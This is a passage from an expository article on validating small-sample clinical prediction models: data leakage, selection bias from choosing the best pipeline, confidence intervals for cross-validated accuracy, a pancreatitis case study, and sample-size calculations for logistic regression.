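Tuning on few patients can also harm the model itself. Gavin Cawley and Nicola Talbot argued in 2010 that a team can overfit the tuning score just as it can overfit the weights, and so choose a setting that suits only its own sample. They found that the effects were often as large as the differences between competing learning methods. The risk depends on how widely a team searches. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting the properties of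 chemicals, notes that the bias may be negligible when a team compares only a few stable models. Trying three shrinkage strengths for a logistic regression is much less risky than searching a grid of several hundred combinations.

### Several records from one patient

Leakage can occur even when a team fixes its predictors and settings in advance, if the dataset holds several records per person. Suppose a dataset has 20 short brain recordings from each of 30 people, and 15 of the people are labelled "ill" at random. Because the labels are random, the true accuracy for new people is 50%. But recordings from the same brain resemble each other. If the team randomly splits the 600 recordings into five folds, about 15 of the same person's 19 other recordings will be in the training data for each test recording. A rule that copies the label of the most similar training recording will then almost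 always copy it from the same person, and so be correct.

Leave-one-out makes this worse, because the same person's 19 other recordings all stay in the training data. Repeating the cross-validation with new shuffles doesn't help. As Baygin and colleagues observe, the scores may agree closely while measuring performance on the wrong task. The team has to keep all of a person's recordings in the same fold, and if it also tunes the model, it should normally do the same in the inner folds. The sample size for any claim about new people is the number of people, 30, rather than the 600 recordings.

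The right unit to split the data by depends on what will be new when someone uses the model. If a clinic wants to monitor patients whose earlier recordings are in the training data, testing on later recordings from the same patients is fair. If the claim is about accuracy at new hospitals, even splitting by patient is too lenient, and the team has to hold out whole hospitals.

### The autism studies and the simulation of Vabalas and colleagues

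*Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues, 2019) combines a survey of published accuracies with a simulation meant to explain them. The survey covered 55 studies, found by April 2019, that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people and reported accuracy. The median study had 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size was −0.70, so sample size accounted for 49% of the variation in accuracy. The correlation was −0.64 among the 41 brain-imaging studies and −0.90 among nine studies with various other measurements. It was −0.61 among the five motion-tracking studies, but with so few studies this could easily be chance.

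The simulation generated 50 random predictors for between 20 and 1,000 people in two equal groups. One pipeline combined a support vector machine with an elaborate search for the best predictors. The other kept the ten predictors that differed most between the groups and fitted a logistic regression. Each pipeline ran 50 times at every sample size under five validation procedures.

| Steps carried out on all the data first | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
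|---|---|---|
| Choice of predictors and tuning | Far above 50% in small samples, still above it at 1,000 | The same |
| Choice of predictors only | Above 50% at every sample size | The same |
| Tuning only | Above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes | Above 50% at one sample size |
| None (nested cross-validation) | No bias | No bias |
| None (single training and test split) | No bias | No bias |

Choosing predictors on all the data inflated accuracy far more than tuning on all the data did. Vabalas and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models that rely less on selecting predictors, since theirs discarded 40 of the 50. In further runs with 100 people, the bias grew with the number of predictors available. A finer tuning grid increased the bias for the support vector machine but not for the logistic regression.

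They call the procedure in the top row "K-fold CV" and conclude that K-fold cross-validation gives biased results. The bias came from choices made before the data were split into folds, though readers can easily take the conclusion as a verdict on cross-validation itself. Nested cross-validation, which did well, is also K-fold cross-validation, but with those choices made inside the folds. The single split also looks better here than it would in most real studies. It normally underestimates accuracy because the model learns from fewer people, but on pure noise learning from fewer people makes no difference.

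A final simulation added a real signal by shifting ten of the 50 predictors by half a standard deviation in one group. Under nested cross-validation, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from roughly 700 people. The leaky procedure gave higher figures, often 100% with fewer than 60 people. Its accuracy didn't follow the same curve because the bias in small samples outweighed the benefit of learning from larger ones.

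### The best of ten honest estimates

Now suppose the invented team leaks nothing. It tries ten complete pipelines, cross-validates each of them correctly, and publishes the one with the highest accuracy. Let all ten have a true accuracy of 70%. If the 60 predictions count as independent, each estimate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{60}} = 0.059$$

or 5.9 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best pipeline should read about 70 + 1.54 × 5.9 = 79%.

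Because the pipelines use the same patients, their estimates won't be independent. With a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance is common to all ten and moves every estimate up or down together. Differences between the pipelines come only from the other half, which has a standard deviation of 5.9 × √0.5 = 4.2 points. The highest estimate is then about 76%.

| Patients | Standard error | Best of ten, independent | Best of ten, correlation 0.5 |
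|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.9 points | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| 240 | 3.0 points | 74.6% | 73.2% |
| 960 | 1.5 points | 72.3% | 71.6% |

The table shows the extreme case, in which the winning pipeline's lead is entirely luck. If the pipelines differ in quality, part of that lead is real. The same calculation applies when developers report the best of several prompts for an AI model.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, carried out this experiment with 124 variants of ten common methods. They used the colon data again and a set of 102 prostate tissues, shuffled the class labels 20 times, and cross-validated every variant, selecting genes inside the folds. For prostate, the median error over all variants and shuffles was 52%, close to a coin toss, but the best of the 124 typically had an error of 41%. For colon, the best typically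 had an error of 31%, compared with 35% for calling every tissue a tumour, since 40 of the 62 are tumours. Much of the bias came from choosing among the ten methods, and trying further settings for each added only moderately to it.

Researchers could also treat the choice of method as a setting and include it in the nested cross-validation. Boulesteix and Strobl considered this very computationally demanding and wanted more research before recommending it. They advise setting aside untouched validation data when a study has enough patients, which they put at about 150. For smaller studies, they suggest reporting the lowest error across methods alongside the lowest error typically found when the labels are shuffled. For the colon data, a team would report that gene data cut the lowest achievable error from 31% to 11%. This comparison accounts for both the number of methods tried and the imbalance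 between the classes.

Journals that prefer high accuracy figures repeat this selection among teams. Suppose many teams each evaluate one pipeline, fixed in advance and truly 70% accurate, on 60 patients, and journals accept only results of 75% or more. About 24% of the teams would reach 75% by luck, and their papers would report 77.5% on average, although none of them did anything wrong. With 600 patients each, fewer than one team in 200 would reach 75%.

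### Are small studies biased because they are small?

Vabalas and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of brain-imaging studies, covering conditions from schizophrenia to Alzheimer's disease, in which smaller samples went with higher accuracy, as they did in the autism survey. They take the correlation as a sign that models trained on small samples give over-optimistic results. Their simulation shows that leakage could produce such a pattern, but not that it did. They broke the correlation down by year and type of measurement but not by validation procedure.

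At least two other things could explain why small studies report higher accuracy than large ones. First, publication bias and choosing the best pipeline both favour results that are high by chance, and accuracy varies more by chance in small samples. Second, the patients may differ. A small study often recruits clear-cut cases at one clinic with one scanner, while a large one pools several sites and includes doubtful diagnoses. In that case, the small study's high accuracy is real for patients like its own.

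These explanations predict different things about what happens when someone checks a small study's published pipeline:

| Explanation | Nested re-analysis of the same data | New patients from the same clinic | Patients elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Accuracy falls | Falls | Falls |
| Selection of lucky results | Little change | Falls | Falls |
| More uniform patients | Little change | Holds up | Falls |

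Testing the model on new patients from the same clinic is the most informative check, because the accuracy should hold up only if uniformity explains it. Without new patients, a review can compare studies by method. If leakage is responsible, the link between accuracy and sample size should be strong among studies that chose predictors on all their data and weak or absent among those that nested every step within the cross-validation. *Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* recorded both the sample size and the type of cross-validation for each study it covered, so a review can obtain this information. Publication bias should be weakest among studies that were registered in advance and published whatever they found. A large dataset from several sites allows a direct test of uniformity, by comparing the accuracy within one site with the accuracy across all sites at the same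 number of patients.

Boulesteix and Strobl provide a partial test of selection with the mix of patients held constant. They drew random subsamples of 60% to 95% from their two real datasets, with the true labels, and recorded the lowest of the 124 error rates each time. The lowest error stayed at 12–13% for colon and 5–6% for prostate at every size, even though models trained on fewer patients should do worse. The estimates varied more in the smaller samples, so the lowest one was low enough by chance to offset the models' loss of accuracy. Selection was strong enough to hide the disadvantage of a small sample, but not to reverse it, as happened in the autism studies. Something else probably contributed to that reversal, and leakage is the obvious candidate because it has a large effect in simulations.

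Small studies report higher accuracy, but a small sample alone does not bias the estimate upward. With every choice made inside the folds, the average accuracy on noise was about 50% at both 20 and 1,000 people. A small sample does make leakage and selection more damaging. For a single paper, what the team did before it made the folds and how many pipelines it tried matter more than how many patients it had.

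Recent reviews suggest that these faults are still common, although few count them exactly. *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, a February 2026 review of autism models based on electrical or optical measurements of brain activity, found several studies that had split their data by sample, so that one participant's trials could fall into both training and test folds. Only a few had kept each participant's trials in the same fold. In *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas*, a 2024 review of models that use medical images of tumours, 34 of 55 papers used resampling, such as cross-validation, and only five of those 34 used nested cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation is adequate if the team made no choices beforehand, but image studies often begin with hundreds of candidate measurements to choose from.

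Testing a model on an independent group of patients would expose an inflated accuracy figure whatever its cause, but few studies do this. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) reviewed 278 studies published since 2016 that diagnose Alzheimer's disease or predict its course. Only about 4% of them, or roughly 11 studies, included such a test.

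## How uncertain a cross-validated accuracy is

Suppose the invented team avoids every fault described so far by fixing one pipeline in advance and repeating every step inside the folds. Its 85% is then not inflated, but another 60 patients from the same clinic could easily have given 78% or 90%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. A method for 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the share it actually achieves is its coverage. To check coverage, one must first decide which true value the interval is supposed to contain.

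### Which accuracy the 85% estimates

| Target | Meaning in the invented study | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the published model | How often the one model fitted to these 60 patients is right about future patients | A doctor who will use that model |
| Average accuracy at 60 | The average over the models that the same procedure would produce from many samples of 60 | A researcher comparing procedures |
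| Average accuracy at 48 | The same average for samples of 48, the size of each training set | Hardly anyone, but five-fold cross-validation estimates it without bias |

Models trained on 48 patients are usually slightly less accurate on average than models trained on 60. The more surprising gap is between the published model's accuracy and the average for models trained on 60 patients. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, cross-validating these 60 patients gives essentially no information about the model fitted to them beyond that average.

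They assume a numerical outcome that equals a weighted sum of the predictors plus normally distributed noise of constant size. The argument has four steps:

1. A least-squares fit divides each outcome into a fitted value and a residual, which is whatever the fit leaves over. Under these assumptions, and for given predictor values, the fitted weights are statistically independent of the residuals.
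2. The published model's error on new patients depends only on how far its weights are from the true ones.
3. The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals. Suppose someone adds twice each patient's age to that patient's outcome. Every temporary model raises its weight for age by two, so every prediction error stays the same.
4. For given predictor values, the cross-validated error is therefore independent of the published model's true error.

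If two teams had patients with identical predictor values but outcomes that differed by chance, each team could report the other's cross-validated error for its own model, and the estimate would be no worse. The same holds for split-sample, out-of-bag and .632 estimates.

The predictor values affect both the estimate and the truth, so the two can still be slightly correlated. Bates and colleagues show that this correlation goes to zero in large studies where the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. If the number of predictors stays fixed as the sample grows, the published model and the average model become nearly the same, so the distinction between them stops mattering. For logistic regression they have simulations rather than a proof, and the correlation in those simulations was small, though larger than for least squares.

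With least squares, 60 patients and ten normally distributed predictors, the published model's error on new patients averages about 1.20σ², where σ² is again the variance that the predictors can't explain. (The earlier figure of 1.17σ² was for fresh outcomes in the same patients.) This error varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.10σ², and the cross-validated estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.24σ². Since the estimate and the model's actual error are nearly unrelated, the typical gap between them is about √(0.24² + 0.10²)σ² = 0.26σ². The doctor's uncertainty is therefore only slightly larger than the researcher's. But the doctor would need data from new patients to learn whether this particular model is one of the better or worse ones that the procedure produces, because cross-validation can't show that.

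### The interval for 51 correct out of 60

The simplest calculation treats the 60 predictions as independent, each with the same chance of being right. The standard error is then √(0.85 × 0.15/60), or 4.6 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from 85% gives a 95% confidence interval of 76% to 94%.

The Wilson interval is more reliable in small samples. It contains every true accuracy $p$ for which a result of 85% would not be surprising:

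$$|0.85 - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{60}}$$

Solving for $p$ gives 74% to 92%. The simple formula uses the standard error at 85%, whereas Wilson's uses the standard error at each candidate value of $p$. Results vary more around 74% than around 92%, so the Wilson interval extends further below 85% than above it. The two intervals differ most when the observed accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If all 60 predictions had been right, the simple interval would run from 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval from 94% to 100%.

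An interval of 74% to 92% includes 80%, the accuracy of predicting survival for everyone. Comparing the two rules patient by patient is a fairer test because both are applied to the same patients. Model A from the earlier table correctly predicts six deaths that the empty rule misses, but misclassifies three survivors that the empty rule gets right. If the two rules were equally accurate, a split of 6 to 3 or more lopsided, in either direction, would occur about half the time. The team therefore has no real evidence that Model A is more accurate than the empty rule, although it may still be more useful.

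The C-statistic is no more certain. With 12 deaths and 48 survivors, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.08 for a value of 0.80, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.64 to 0.96.

These intervals are wide even at sample sizes that many fields would consider reasonable. With 100 patients, the simple formula gives ±8.5 points at an accuracy of 75% and ±9.8 points at 50%. Gaël Varoquaux's *Cross-validation failure* (2018), a paper on brain imaging, puts the error bars at about ±10% for 100 samples and warns that the standard error across folds strongly understates them. Binomial sampling error with 100 people accounts for most of an error bar that size.

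The binomial calculation accounts only for chance in which patients the team tests. That would be enough if the team were testing a finished model on 60 new patients. In cross-validation, the team also uses the 60 patients to train the models. A different 60 would have produced five different temporary models, some better and some worse. This adds uncertainty, so the width of the binomial interval is best treated as a minimum.

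### Why the spread across folds is too small

Many papers calculate the uncertainty from the spread of the fold accuracies instead. The invented team's five fold accuracies are 92%, 83%, 75%, 92% and 83%, with a standard deviation of 7.0 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 3.1 points. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 79% to 91%, which is narrower than the binomial floor.

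One problem is that five values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the 60 predictions were independent and 85% accurate, the accuracy on a fold of 12 would have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the team's 7.0 is probably low by chance. Statisticians allow for having only five values by using a multiplier of 2.78, which widens the interval to 76–94%.

A larger multiplier doesn't help with dependence between the folds. Let $v$ be the variance of one fold's accuracy over repeated studies, $c$ the covariance between two folds, and $s^2$ the variance that the team calculates from its $k$ fold accuracies. The true variance of the average is

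$$\frac{v}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,c$$

whereas $s^2/k$ is on average only $(v - c)/k$. Subtracting one from the other leaves exactly $c$. The estimate is too small by the full covariance, however many folds the team uses. Whatever raises or lowers all five accuracies together is part of the true uncertainty, but it leaves no trace in the differences between folds.

The covariance arises because the folds share their training data. Any two of the temporary models have 36 of their 48 training patients in common. Each patient in one test fold also helps to train the models tested on the other four folds. If the sample includes a few misleading patients, they make most of the temporary models less accurate.

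Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet described this dependence with three numbers in 2004. Score each patient 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Let $a_1$ be the variance of one patient's score, $a_2$ the covariance between two patients in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance between two patients in different folds. For 60 patients in five folds, the variance of the overall error rate is

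$$\frac{1}{60}a_1 + \frac{11}{60}a_2 + \frac{48}{60}a_3$$

The binomial formula keeps the $a_1$ term and sets the others to zero. Those terms may be tiny for any one pair of patients, but they add up across 1,770 pairs. In one simulation by Bates and colleagues, with 90 cases, the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate. An average correlation of 0.019 between patients' scores would be enough to produce that difference.

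Bengio and Grandvalet also proved that the team can't simply estimate the missing terms from its results. When patients are drawn independently from one population and k-fold cross-validation is run once, no formula that uses only the held-out errors from that run can give an unbiased estimate of the variance for every possible population.

If $\mu$ is the true error rate, the square of one patient's score averages $a_1 + \mu^2$. The product of two patients' scores averages $a_2 + \mu^2$ within a fold and $a_3 + \mu^2$ between folds. Combining these in the proportions 1/60, 11/60 and 48/60, which add up to one, gives the variance plus $\mu^2$. To isolate the variance, the team would need a separate unbiased estimate of $\mu^2$. The square of the observed overall error rate also averages the variance plus $\mu^2$, so subtracting it would remove the variance too.

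A team can work around the theorem by accepting some bias, making assumptions about the model, or fitting more models on other splits of the data. The better interval methods all do at least one of these.

### What repeating the cross-validation removes

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the variance back to individual patients. Each patient affects the result in two roles, as a test case and as part of the training data for other patients' predictions. In ordinary k-fold cross-validation every patient has the same weight in both roles, and the variance for $n$ patients is

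$$\frac{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma}{n} + \text{terms for pairs and larger groups of patients}$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much patients differ in how hard they are to predict, which is roughly what the binomial formula covers. The term $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much they differ in their effect on the models they help to train. The covariance $\gamma$ measures how a patient's difficulty and effect on the models vary together. For example, a patient with a wrongly recorded outcome will probably count as an error when tested and also make the other predictions worse, which makes $\gamma$ positive.

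The identity is exact at every sample size if the patients are independent, the split doesn't depend on their data, and the fit doesn't depend on their order. For the C-statistic, the split may depend on who had the event. The terms for pairs add up to zero or more, as do the terms for triples and for each larger group size, so leaving them out can only understate the variance.

The training terms, $\sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma$, fade as the sample grows if the team fits the model by minimising the same measure that it reports, because small changes in the weights hardly affect performance near the minimum. The team can't assume this when it reports accuracy for logistic regression, which minimises a different measure. In a simulation that judged a smoothing method by its Brier score (the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome), the training terms made up 45% of the main part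 of the variance. The terms can also be negative, in which case the binomial interval would be too wide, so the binomial variance is usually but not always a floor.

O'Connell and Speiser also split the variance by its source. Sampling variance comes from which patients the team happened to recruit. Split noise comes from how the shuffle happened to assign them to folds. If the team repeats the whole cross-validation $R$ times with new shuffles and averages the results, then

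$$\text{total variance} = \text{sampling variance} + \frac{\text{split noise of one run}}{R}$$

Averaging repeated runs of cross-validation reduces the split noise but not the sampling variance. When Smith and colleagues repeated 10-fold cross-validation on a Down syndrome dataset, averaging 20 runs shrank the range of their C-statistics by a factor of 5, close to the factor of √20, or 4.5, that the formula predicts for the spread. Further repetition would have narrowed the range almost to a single value, but that value would still have been the result for one set of about 80 pregnancies.

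Some models have hardly any split noise to remove. The simplest model for the invented study predicts the same risk for everyone, namely the death rate in its training data. With a true death rate of 20% and five unstratified folds, split noise accounts for just under 2% of the total variance of this model's cross-validated Brier score, according to O'Connell and Speiser's formulas. Even unlimited repetition would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.0321 to 0.0318.

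A paper that reports "0.88 ± 0.01 over 100 repetitions" may accurately show how much the estimate varies when the same data are reshuffled into different folds, while leaving out almost all of the estimate's uncertainty. The spread across repetitions is not a standard error for the model's performance.

In O'Connell and Speiser's theory, the main part of the variance is the same for any number of folds, provided the fitting procedure depends only on its own training set. Under some further conditions, which they expect most sensible methods to meet, leave-one-out has the smallest variance for measures averaged over single patients. This contradicts textbooks, which often warn that leave-one-out has a high variance because its training sets overlap almost completely.

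When the C-statistic is calculated within folds, using more folds increases split noise because fewer pairs of patients share a fold. In simulations with 250, 500 and 1,000 cases, the C-statistic varied less with five folds than with ten.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

The most direct way to judge an interval method is to run it on thousands of samples for which the true value is known. Bates and colleagues did this for 90% intervals, which should miss the true value 10% of the time. Their baseline, the naive interval, uses the standard deviation of the individual prediction errors divided by √n as its standard error. For accuracy, this is nearly the same as the simple binomial interval. In their opening example, with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors of which only four mattered, the naive interval missed 31% of the time and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to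 miss only 10%.

They propose a form of nested cross-validation as a remedy. The inner loop here estimates the error of the estimate; it doesn't tune anything. With five folds, it works like this:

1. The team sets aside one fold of 12 patients and runs a four-fold cross-validation on the other 48, which gives an estimated accuracy.
2. It fits a model to all 48 and measures its accuracy on the 12.
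3. It squares the difference between the two figures. The difference has two causes: the estimate from the 48 is off, and 12 patients are too few to measure accuracy well.
4. It calculates how much variance the small test group alone would cause, and subtracts that.
5. It repeats this for every fold and for perhaps 200 random splits, averages the results, and scales them from 48 patients up to 60.

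Suppose the squared differences average 0.0144, a typical gap of 12 points. The small test groups account for about 0.85 × 0.15/12 = 0.0106 of that, which leaves 0.0038. Multiplying by 4/5 gives 0.0030, and the square root is a standard error of 5.5 points, compared with 4.6 from the binomial formula. The method avoids Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem by fitting many more models, here 200 × 5 × (4 + 1) = 5,000 instead of five.

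The table gives the share of 90% intervals that missed the true error of the model fitted to the full sample. The single split used 80% of the cases for fitting and 20% for testing.

| Data | Cases | Naive | Nested | Single split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 predictors, weak signal | 100 | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| Simulated, 20 predictors, stronger signal | 100 | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Simulated, 1,000 predictors | 90 | 28% | 13% | 16% |
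| Simulated, 1,000 correlated predictors | 90 | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| Corn or oats from radar images, 174 predictors | 50 | 14% | 8% | 35% |
| The same | 100 | 12% | 9% | 19% |
| Crime rates of US communities, 99 predictors | 50 | 24% | 14% | 34% |
| The same | 100 | 17% | 9% | 25% |

Nested cross-validation came closer to 10% in nearly every row, but it isn't fully reliable with 50 cases. It subtracts one noisy number from another, and in small samples the result can be implausibly small or even negative, so Bates and colleagues never let the standard error fall below the naive one. The intervals also have to be wider, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 in the simulations and 2.8 for the 50 communities.

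The single split has a high failure rate on the crop data because, with 50 cases, it tests on only ten. The model's true error rate is about 11%, so about a third of these test groups will contain no errors, and the interval will then lie too close to zero.

For the invented study, with three predictors and 60 patients, the naive interval is probably less bad than in the rows with 1,000 predictors. Bates and colleagues expect it to improve as the number of cases per predictor rises and as the model shrinks its weights more, but the interval still missed about 15% of the time in a linear model with ten cases per predictor. If, as a rough worst case, the invented study's variance were also 2.65 times the binomial variance, its 60 patients would carry as much information as 23 independent ones, and the Wilson interval would stretch from 65% to 94%.

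Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a much cheaper correction in 2003. They assumed that the results of two random splits have a correlation equal to the share of cases used for testing. The variance of the average then becomes

$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

With five splits and a fifth of the patients in each test group, the bracketed term is 1/5 + 12/48 = 0.45 instead of 0.20, so the standard error grows by a factor of √(0.45/0.20) = 1.5. The invented team's standard error rises from 3.1 to 4.7 points. With the multiplier of 2.78, the interval is 72% to 98%.

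Nadeau and Bengio derived the correction for repeated random splits, whose test groups can overlap. The folds in five-fold cross-validation never overlap, so the factor of 1.5 is a rule of thumb there. If the temporary models barely differ, the folds are nearly independent and the correction makes the interval too wide. In the example where the naive interval needed to be 1.6 times as wide, a factor of 1.5 would have been about right. O'Connell and Speiser show that even for random splits, the assumed correlation holds only under a special condition on the training terms, and that otherwise the corrected interval can be too wide or too narrow. The correction also depends on $s$, which is a weak estimate because it comes from only five numbers.

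Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, prove that an interval based on the individual prediction errors has the right coverage in large samples. When the measure is accuracy, their variance is $p(1-p)/n$, which gives the naive interval. This is consistent with Bates and colleagues because the two papers have different targets. Bayle and colleagues want the interval to contain the average accuracy of the $k$ temporary models from that run, which is a fourth target besides the three in the first table. With those models held fixed, most of the variation in the training data no longer counts as error.

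Their proof requires stability, meaning that replacing one training patient has little effect on how the model's errors vary from patient to patient, and that this effect shrinks fast enough as the sample grows. They measured coverage on particle physics and flight delay data with samples of 700 to 11,000. Their 95% intervals contained the target about 95% of the time, and so did Nadeau and Bengio's corrected intervals, which were wider. This is good evidence that the intervals work for studies with thousands of cases, but it doesn't show that they work for 60 patients, where one unusual patient can noticeably change a model. The team also discards the temporary models, so the average accuracy of those models matters only to the extent that it is close to the published model's accuracy.

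A team could also bootstrap the whole procedure by drawing new samples from its 60 patients, running the complete cross-validation on each, and measuring how much the results vary. Naive resampling causes leakage, because copies of the same patient end up in both training and test folds. In 2025, Cai and colleagues instead gave the patients random weights and used a statistical model to separate the split noise from the rest of the variation. According to O'Connell and Speiser, this captures the main part of the sampling variance, including the training terms, for the average accuracy of models trained on as many patients as the training sets contain. It leaves out the terms for pairs and larger groups of patients, which matter most in small samples, and it requires thousands of model fits.

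| Method | 95% interval for 51 of 60 | Main weakness in a small study |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 74% to 92% | Ignores variation in the training data |
| Individual errors (naive; Bayle and colleagues) | 76% to 94% | The same, unless the temporary models are the target |
| Spread of five folds, multiplier 2.78 | 76% to 94% | The same, and rests on five numbers |
| Nadeau and Bengio | 72% to 98% | Assumes a correlation, and rests on five numbers |
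| Nested, with the illustrative 5.5 points | 74% to 96% | Noisy with about 50 cases, and needs thousands of fits |

For a small study with few predictors, the Wilson interval is a sensible minimum that any reader can calculate from a published accuracy. A team with access to the data can do better with nested cross-validation. None of these methods corrects a biased figure, so if leakage or choosing the best of several pipelines has inflated the 85%, the interval will be centred too high.

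### A study of 111 patients with pancreatitis

Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Lactate Dehydrogenase, Interleukin‐6, and 24 h Intra‐Abdominal Pressure Exhibit Early Predictive Value*, studied 111 intensive-care patients with pancreatitis caused by very high blood fats. Sixty-one of them developed acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a dangerous form of lung failure. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to identify those patients early, using two blood-test results and the pressure in the abdomen as predictors.

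Five-fold cross-validation gave a mean accuracy of 0.784 and a mean AUROC (the C-statistic) of 0.890. Across the folds, AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, and sensitivity, the share of ARDS cases the model identified, ranged from 0.583 to 1.000. Zhu and colleagues call this variation typical of small-sample cross-validation and conclude that the results "confirm that the model is stable and does not exhibit substantial overfitting".

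The paper gives no interval for its accuracy of 0.784, which corresponds to about 87 correct predictions out of 111. The 95% Wilson interval is 70% to 85%. Predicting ARDS for every patient would have been right 55% of the time, so the model clearly does better than that. But the interval allows for anywhere from 15 to 30 errors per 100 patients.

They are right that the variation between folds is not unusual. A fold has about 22 patients, 12 of them with ARDS. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 0.89 measured on so few patients has a standard error of about 0.07, and five independent values would typically span 2.3 standard errors, or about 0.17. The observed span was 0.15. The sensitivities vary more than expected, but if the true sensitivity is a little under 80%, a range at least that wide would occur by chance roughly one time in ten.

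The fold results are compatible with the model being stable but can't confirm it, because folds of 22 patients vary so much by chance that a moderately unstable model would give similar results. The mean of 0.890 doesn't confirm stability either, since all five training sets come from the same 111 patients and could share the same quirks.

The evidence on overfitting is mixed. The bootstrap correction lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.907 to 0.894, but Zhu and colleagues report an interval only for the uncorrected figure (0.849 to 0.957). The calibration slope of 0.846 is below the ideal of 1, a typical sign of overfitting. They describe choosing the predictors using data from all 111 patients, and they don't mention repeating that choice inside the folds. If they didn't repeat it, the 0.784 may be somewhat too high as well as uncertain.

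They could have used their 1,000 bootstrap samples to test stability more directly. They could have repeated the choice of predictors in each sample and counted how often the same three ranked highest. They could also have compared the risks that the 1,000 resulting models predict for the same patient. If one patient's predicted risk of ARDS ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the sample, doctors would have reason to distrust the paper's online calculator, even if the average AUROC barely changed.

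## How many patients are enough, and what external validation adds

A study can be too small to fit a model that would come out much the same in another sample, or too small to measure how well a finished model performs. People often treat these as one problem, but they require different sample sizes. Fitting a logistic regression with ten candidate predictors may take about 850 patients. Measuring an accuracy of 85% to within 5 percentage points takes 196 new patients, however many predictors the model has.

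### Ten events per predictor

For years, the usual rule for fitting a model was to have ten events for each predictor, which *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) traces to Peduzzi and colleagues in 1996. Under this rule, the invented team's 12 deaths would support one predictor rather than three.

The evidence for the rule of ten events per variable was weaker than its popularity suggests. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) points out that the simulations behind it mostly examined errors in the model's weights, not in its predicted risks. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) looked at three earlier simulation studies and found that only one supported a minimum of ten. Other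 researchers have proposed minimums from fewer than ten to 50.

Two examples from Riley and colleagues show why no single number works:

| | Pre-eclampsia in pregnancy | Return of a blood clot |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate weights | 30 | 30 |
| Expected fit (R², explained below) | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| Patients needed | 5,249 | 5,143 |
| Events among them | 263 | 692 |
| Events per weight | 8.8 | 23.1 |

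The two studies need almost the same number of patients, but the blood-clot study would record far more events because blood clots return more often than pre-eclampsia occurs. Requiring ten events per weight would mean 300 events in each study, which is more than the pre-eclampsia study needs but less than half of what the blood-clot study needs.

A model can also have more weights than predictors. A tumour grade with three categories takes two weights, and so does a simple curve for the effect of age. The count includes every candidate weight, even those the team later drops.

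### Four calculations for fitting a model

For yes/no outcomes, Riley and colleagues replace the rule with four calculations and take the largest result as the minimum sample size. The calculations give the number of patients needed to estimate the overall event rate precisely, to keep predicted risks close to the true ones on average, to limit optimism in the model's apparent fit, and to ensure that the model needs little shrinkage. The last of these usually requires the most patients.

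The calculation uses the Cox-Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors improve the model's fit. For a yes/no outcome, its maximum is 0.63 when 20% of patients have the event and 0.11 when 1% do, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean a poor model. The shrinkage factor $S$ is the number the team would have to multiply the model's weights by to stop its predictions being too extreme for new patients. It is roughly the calibration slope to expect. Riley and colleagues aim for an $S$ of 0.9, which reduces the weights by 10%.

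The formula follows from three steps:

1. The likelihood-ratio statistic, $LR$, measures how much better the model fits with its predictors than without them. A worthless predictor raises it by about 1 on average, by pure chance. With $p$ weights, about $p$ of the total is therefore noise, which gives $S = 1 - p/LR$.
2. By definition, $LR = -n\ln(1 - R^2_{\text{apparent}})$ for $n$ patients.
3. The apparent R² is too high. Taking the true value as $S$ times the apparent one gives $R^2_{\text{apparent}} = R^2/S$.

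Substituting and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1 - R^2/S)}$$

With 10 predictors, an R² of 0.1 and an $S$ of 0.9, the logarithm is ln(1 − 0.111) = −0.1178. Multiplying by −0.1 gives 0.01178, and dividing 10 by that gives 849 patients. The event rate doesn't appear in the formula, which is why the pre-eclampsia and blood-clot studies needed similar numbers of patients.

For the invented study's death rate of 20% and an R² of 0.1, the four calculations give:

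| Requirement | Patients, 3 predictors | Patients, 10 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Overall death rate known to within 5 points | 246 | 246 |
| Predicted risks wrong by 5 points on average | 125 | 380 |
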